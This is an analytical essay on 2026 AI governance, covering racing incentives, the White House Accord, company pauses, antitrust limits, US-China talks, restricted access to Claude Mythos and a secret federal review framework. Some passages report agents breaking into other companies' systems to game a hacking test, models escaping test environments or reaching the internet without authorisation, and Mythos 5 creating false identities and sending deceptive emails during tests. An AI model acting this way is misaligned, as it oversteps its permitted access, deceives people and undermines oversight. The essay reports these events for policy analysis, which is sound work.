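In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. Some of OpenAI's researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The prisoner's dilemma in the article's title is the one-round version of the repeated game. Each side would prefer that everyone held back, but does better for itself by racing, whatever the others do.

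On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Thirty companies probably wouldn't have responded that fast. But a public endorsement is easy to give, and Berkowitz noted that the four had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

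Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other developers. If such evaluators could tell other developers about a broken promise, rivals would notice cheating sooner. In the table, the delay before rivals notice cheating matters as much as the number of firms.

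Amodei also accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Epoch AI estimates that China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, so the American companies couldn't slow down for that long unless China did too. A theft that shortened the lead would leave them even less time.

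David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators or an election stunt.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. The document bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and each company promises four layers of controls:

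- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make the same check.
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them.

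The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the agreement, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new legal requirements. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development.

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race because each developer can still choose how much compute to put into capability research and still gains as much from going faster. Audits could make developers take more care at a given speed. But in the model, requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the usual amount, lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

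These figures depend on Gan's very pessimistic starting point, but the argument about incentives doesn't. Audits could still slow a developer indirectly if an auditor found a fault that took months to fix and the board insisted on a repair before training continued, but the Accord leaves that decision to the company. It also sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board and not to rivals, so it does little to help developers trust each other.

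Supporters claim instead that the industry can govern itself. Trump called the Accord morally binding and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that safety was how companies earned trust. The need for trust gives companies a reason to avoid scandals, which might work well for faults that customers can see but would work less well for dangers that appear in unreleased models. Amodei signed too, but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

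### Whether rivals slowed when OpenAI paused

The Accord came during the best available test of whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also paused some training in August, when another unreleased model escaped its test environment.

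There is no public sign that a rival stopped training during those 12 days in September. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. That release is weak evidence about training, because Google had already built the model. OpenAI announced many new products on 29 September, so its pause did not extend to sales.

Anthropic did slow down two months later. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's example may have made the decision easier, but the two companies did not hold back at the same time, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

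Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. If it trained such a model every six months, the waits would take up about 8% of the time, but they would slow research by less than that if staff could use the two weeks to prepare. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit.

In Gan's baseline, when one developer holds back, its rivals also slow down somewhat. The September pause was far too short to test that prediction, because a rival would barely have had time to change its plans. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks after the pause ended.

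These pauses are still surprising if developers care only about winning. Both companies admitted that slowing down hurt them competitively, and neither had a promise from its rivals to do the same. Losing control of a model can harm its own developer first, through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, a harm that the simple repeated game leaves out. Fear of an accident seems to have delayed developers more than any agreement has.

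### What antitrust law permits

Antitrust law exists to prevent a small group of competitors from agreeing to supply less. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, courts usually rule the agreement illegal without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements case by case.

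A joint pause could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, because the companies would be agreeing to delay new models. A good motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested in June.

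Companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety itself. In 2025 Felstead listed several ways to do so, including reporting incidents to each other, writing technical standards and testing each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried that year. These are easier to defend legally because no company has to sell less, although a newcomer might challenge a standard that shut it out. Exchanging detailed plans for future models is riskier, since companies could use the information to avoid competing. Felstead also thought that fear of lawsuits could discourage harmless cooperation. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which made the legal position less clear.

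Any company can lawfully pause on its own, as OpenAI did. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. But the president's approval does not protect an illegal agreement. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials who had tacitly approved a scheme could not give it immunity. So Trump's signature on the Accord would not have made it legally safe for the companies to add a limit on how fast they develop AI.

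Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The concern is reasonable, because a pause that the leaders designed could preserve the current ranking, and they would decide when it ended.

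A law would avoid much of this problem because it could apply to newcomers and leaders alike, carry penalties, and give an official the power to inspect. On 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation that would include speed limits. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. Amodei's proposal would restrict the rate of progress, while theirs would restrict the level that models may reach, so the two leading companies have not agreed on what to limit.

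### The United States and China

The smallest possible group for an agreement is the US and Chinese governments. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after Xi met Donald Trump in Washington, the two governments agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), which described the summit as short on breakthroughs. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

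In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) praised the incident hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. But the two governments had not announced any agreed limit on AI development by early December.

A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other without orders from its own government. But it wouldn't let either side see how far the other has got. Each government could hide a secret project for a long time, and each fears that the other might win permanently. Under those conditions, shown in the bottom right corner of the table, even two equal parties can't sustain cooperation.

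Beijing can also make promises for its developers more easily than Washington can. It has several ways to direct its companies, while Trump's agreement with American developers is voluntary. If he promised Xi that American companies would slow down, he would need a law to guarantee it. China would have to trust at least five American developers, and the United States would have to trust at least the six Chinese developers that its agencies accused of distillation. Security would help with this only if inspectors could use it to confirm where the models were running.

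The dispute over copying did not prevent the two sides from reaching a limited agreement. The American agencies published their advisory on distillation about two and a half weeks before the summit, and the channel still went ahead. The dispute continued in October, when the State Department imposed its sanctions over the Google case. A hotline is easier to maintain during such a dispute than a treaty that requires each side to admit the other's inspectors.

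### How much the small numbers helped

The Accord did not need a small group, because a larger one can easily sign a voluntary text that leaves each member to judge its own conduct. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) and all five developers that later signed the Accord. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. On paper, this went further than what six companies promised in 2026.

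The American companies could talk more easily because there were few of them. Three leaders could endorse a rival's essay within a day, and Trump could seat all the signatories at one table. That may help if they ever negotiate a harder agreement. But it was not enough to produce a speed limit, because the companies lacked legal permission, a shared definition of "slow", a way to check on each other and any promise from China. Having one or two fewer developers would not have solved any of these problems.

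The number of developers would matter more for a binding limit with inspectors, because each additional company would have to be inspected and might break away. Nobody has tried such a limit yet. If the companies did, stronger weight security would help them mainly by protecting their lead over China, which Amodei treats as the maximum amount by which they can slow down.

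## Restricted models and confidential rules in the United States, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. In June the US government forced two later Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. In August it finished rules for reviewing new models, and it has refused to publish the rules. Anthropic and the government both cited security. Critics replied that such measures entrench the leading companies and hide important decisions from everyone else.

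### Who could use Claude Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted maintainers of important software to fix its flaws before then.

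Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for doing this, started with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free use for them all, a little under $2 million each on average. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

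Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to prevent misuse rather than theft, but the restriction still depended on keeping the weights secure, because a thief with a copy could use the model without Anthropic's approval. Vetting customers can also fail. Members of an online forum got into Mythos through a contractor on the first day.

When the partners fix flaws in their software, everyone who installs the updates benefits. But organisations outside the scheme couldn't search their own systems with Mythos, the best tool available, and small security firms had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had access to it. The partners included Google, a rival frontier developer, so Anthropic was not simply shutting out its competitors. But selling Mythos to so few customers also kept it away from companies that might have distilled it.

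Outside researchers could not test Anthropic's claims about the model themselves, but they had a 244-page description of it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published such a document for a model it was not selling.

The restriction loosened fairly quickly. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. By November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model, and scored 74.6% and 75.3% respectively on a test of scientific work. The price of Mythos had also fallen 68%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and security teams could apply for one of three levels of access. Customers without access to Mythos now lose little, except for work in cybersecurity and biology.

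### The June order and the 18-day suspension

Mythos also changed policy in Washington. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

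The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order says it does not authorise a compulsory licence. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, but the administration dropped it after the industry complained.

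Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using them. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and switched both models off for everyone. While the order was in force, the government let about 100 organisations on an unpublished list use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order on 30 June.

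*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) is a customer's sworn account of the suspension. Rothrock's small company, Legion, makes software for litigators. He was using Fable 5 on four large projects when he discovered it was gone. Legion was not on the list of trusted partners and never learned why. Rothrock pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was still on sale, had the ability that reportedly worried officials. He also said that a rule against foreigners affects whom he can employ, because his developers live in Canada.

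The government treated OpenAI less harshly than Anthropic. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen the action against Anthropic. The think tank, which leans Democratic, accepts that this action may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one president could decide in secret who gets a powerful model first. For example, he might approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee.

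"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, when one company lost the right to sell its models and another waited for permission. It is harder to tell whether the term still describes the system. In the autumn, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners 13 days before releasing it to the public, and outsiders cannot know whether the government asked for that delay.

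### A framework that only its participants have read

On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026).

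The public knows about the framework's contents from people who were briefed on it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log every access, and the developer's staff can make only limited use of them.

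That last rule could affect the race because a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and a month of limited use would slow this down. Each developer would have less reason to fear falling behind by obeying the rule if it knew its rivals were obeying it too, but it can't know this while the list of participants is secret.

Smaller developers complained that the large ones had helped write the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico. They asked to keep running A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a product on different users, without government interference, and the White House agreed. The officials who presented the framework in August mostly left out smaller and open-source companies,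 according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

Leaving open-weight models out of the framework could help or harm their developers. They avoid the review, which makes it easier to catch up, but Nolan found that some of them expected customers to prefer closed models that the government seemed to have approved. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering adding open models.

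Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, explained why secret rules might favour established companies more than strict public rules do. Chavez founds and invests in start-ups, and built several data companies while Europe and America were introducing strict privacy laws. Everyone could read those laws, so a new company could design its product to comply, or help other companies comply for a fee. A company can't do either with a rule it hasn't seen. Established developers can ask officials what a rule means, but a start-up usually has no contacts in Washington.

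On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI 2026). They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but asked it to publish the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

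### The government's reasons for secrecy

According to Mitchell, officials at first gave two informal reasons: national security and the fact that the document was still changing. They had to give formal reasons after Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records in August and sued for them on 1 September. The request also covered the companies taking part and the government's legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

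On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the office's list of the records and the legal grounds for withholding each.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
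| A draft of the executive order, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The government withheld the record about its legal authority to protect private discussions between officials and lawyers. It did not claim that releasing the record would endanger national security. Protecting such discussions is a normal reason to withhold a draft, but it doesn't prevent the government from publishing a new explanation of which law it is relying on.

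The messages naming trusted partners are more sensitive. The government took the names from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would show hackers which organisations to attack to reach a model. But Anthropic itself had published the names of its first eleven partners. Officials could also explain how they choose partners without naming any. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a proposal for published criteria and independent assessment. The dates of the messages show that officials kept clearing partners for at least eleven weeks after withdrawing the June directive.

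The case for hiding the framework itself depends on what the seven pages contain. If they describe the classified tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn what the Americans can detect. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. He seems to be right. The office replied that it could not separate any part of the records for release. That is hard to believe, because the document must include ordinary steps such as when to submit a model and to whom.

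### The July letter on open weights

While officials were finishing the framework, the industry was arguing about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and some American officials were reportedly considering whether to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a large group of companies replied with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which now has more than 200 signatories.

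The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition, because many organisations can adapt and sell a capable model without training one from scratch. They add that customers can keep their data on their own machines, change the model to suit their work, and avoid depending on one supplier. They admit that a developer can't recall weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers access to compute and shared training data, and to avoid early restrictions on open models.

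They criticize closed developers on security grounds, arguing that closed models can also fail, or fall into the wrong hands, without outsiders noticing. They add that relying on a few closed models means one failure affects a great many people, while open models let many researchers look for faults.

Dario Amodei responded within days in a statement on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American developers from competition but would not stop a criminal from downloading one. It also would not address his greatest worry, an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's. The most dangerous model, he wrote, might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

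Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, an attacker with a good enough model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

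On software, the signatories have the better case, since a flaw that defenders fix stays fixed. Amodei's doubt about biology is just as reasonable, and testing each model for such abilities before release would be better than assuming an answer. But the two sides' interests also influence what they ask for:

- Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the purpose. Most of the smaller signatories build products on other companies' models, and cheap open ones lower their costs.
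- Google and OpenAI sell mainly closed models but signed anyway, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Signing cost them little, because nothing in the letter commits them to releasing their own best models.
- Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back the Chinese developers that undercut its prices. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations that the company wanted to protect its closed models from competition, which Amodei rejected.

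Compulsory testing could also restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model failed a test, its developer could block dangerous requests or sell it only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. An open-weight developer can do neither after releasing the weights, so it might have to keep them private. That would be the right result if the danger was real, but it would still benefit companies that sell closed models.

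### What developers can publish without helping a thief

The signatories are right that outsiders can't see when a closed model fails. Releasing the weights is one remedy, but developers can publish a lot about a model while keeping its weights secret. Developers tend to guard four things together, although these differ greatly in how useful they would be to a thief.

| What a developer keeps secret | How much publication helps a thief or rival | What outsiders gain |
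|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gives away the whole model | They can run, study and change it |
| Methods | Helps a lot, if the rival has compute | They can check the research and build on it |
| Capabilities | Helps a little, by showing what is possible and what is worth stealing | They can prepare for what the model can do |
| Safety conduct | Hardly helps, if details of the defences stay secret | They can judge how careful the developer is |

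Capabilities are the least clear case. OpenAI's o1 helped rivals by showing that longer thinking worked, and a full account of how a model broke into a system could help criminals. A test score reveals much less. Anthropic published Mythos's scores and many details of its behaviour, but nobody could use them to run Mythos. The organisations with most reason to know, such as the makers of vulnerable software, also learned that they needed to hurry.

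Outside testers can report dangerous behaviour in the same way. According to Nolan, the UK's AISI found in the summer of 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some of its safeguards. Publishing the finding gave thieves nothing they could use, and warned other testers to control their experiments better.

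In June the White House told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing evaluations of advanced models and to send the results only to other parts of government (Mahasenan, 2026, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*). Gizmodo relayed a report that the reason was fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. That would justify leaving out the details of an attack, but it is a weak reason to hide the overall result. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute warned that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".

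Current laws already require developers to disclose their conduct while letting them withhold secrets that need protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken their security, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

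SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft by a foreign state might not have to report it. Requiring developers to report every known theft to the government confidentially would close this gap without revealing anything to other thieves. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

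Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send regulators a full report on each of their most capable models, and publish a shortened version where the public needs one. The White House could similarly keep the tests in its framework classified while publishing who decides, on what grounds and by what deadline, and what right of appeal exists.

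A developer can keep some information secret and still let others check it later. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Recovering a detailed document from its hash is practically impossible, and changing a single letter of the document produces a different hash. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can compute its hash to confirm that the company had that exact description in April.

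A developer could do the same with its internal incident reports, and publish them once it was safe to do so. This would prove that it hadn't rewritten the reports, but not that they were true or complete. To check that, somebody independent has to look at the records. An auditor can inspect weights, methods and defences under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only whether the developer kept its promises. In the White House Accord, six companies promised to hire auditors, but these auditors report to each company's own board, so the public may never see their conclusions.

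Secrecy about a developer's conduct can also hide a decision that critics would have stopped. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen its models' answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers objected that Anthropic was changing the model's behaviour without telling anyone, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Openly refusing such users would have protected its models without misleading honest researchers its detectors flagged by mistake.

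### Where entrenchment comes from

Much of the evidence about restricted access in 2026 concerns customers, not developers. Legion and the start-ups that Chavez funds build products on top of frontier models and don't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. A security firm that gets Mythos early gains an advantage over other security firms. Restricted access harms competition among these customers, but it doesn't directly affect how many organisations can train a frontier model.

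Compute and capital affect the number of developers far more than security does. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions, and says universities can hardly get access to the systems their research made possible. If the government published its framework and every developer stopped guarding its methods, a start-up with $1 billion would learn a lot but still couldn't pay for a data centre like Colossus 2. Nobody has measured how much each barrier contributes, but xAI's rise suggests that money matters more than security.

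The signatories of the open-weights letter seem to agree, since they asked the government to help start-ups get compute. Such help would do more for new developers than publishing the framework would.

Regulation has so far had mixed effects. The framework covers only closed models at the state of the art, so it directly burdens only the leaders until a newcomer is close to catching up. The June suspension hurt Anthropic while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5. A system run this way gives an advantage to whichever company the administration favours, so it may not entrench all the leaders equally. Investors in a newcomer have to allow for the risk that it won't be favoured.

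Security helps entrench leading developers mainly by keeping rivals from learning how the best models work, but it contributes less than compute or regulation. Delays for customers have been short. Those outside OpenAI's preview waited 12 days for GPT-5.6, and those outside Glasswing waited about two months for a public version of Mythos. Open-weight models already trail the best public closed ones by about six months.

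Restricted access could matter much more if AI research is automated. A company that can't use the best model today mostly loses a good tool for writing software or finding flaws in it. If that model did most AI research, a developer without it would fall further behind every month, even with plenty of chips. Whoever chose the trusted partners would then decide which companies could stay near the frontier, and keeping the criteria secret would do far more damage than it has so far.
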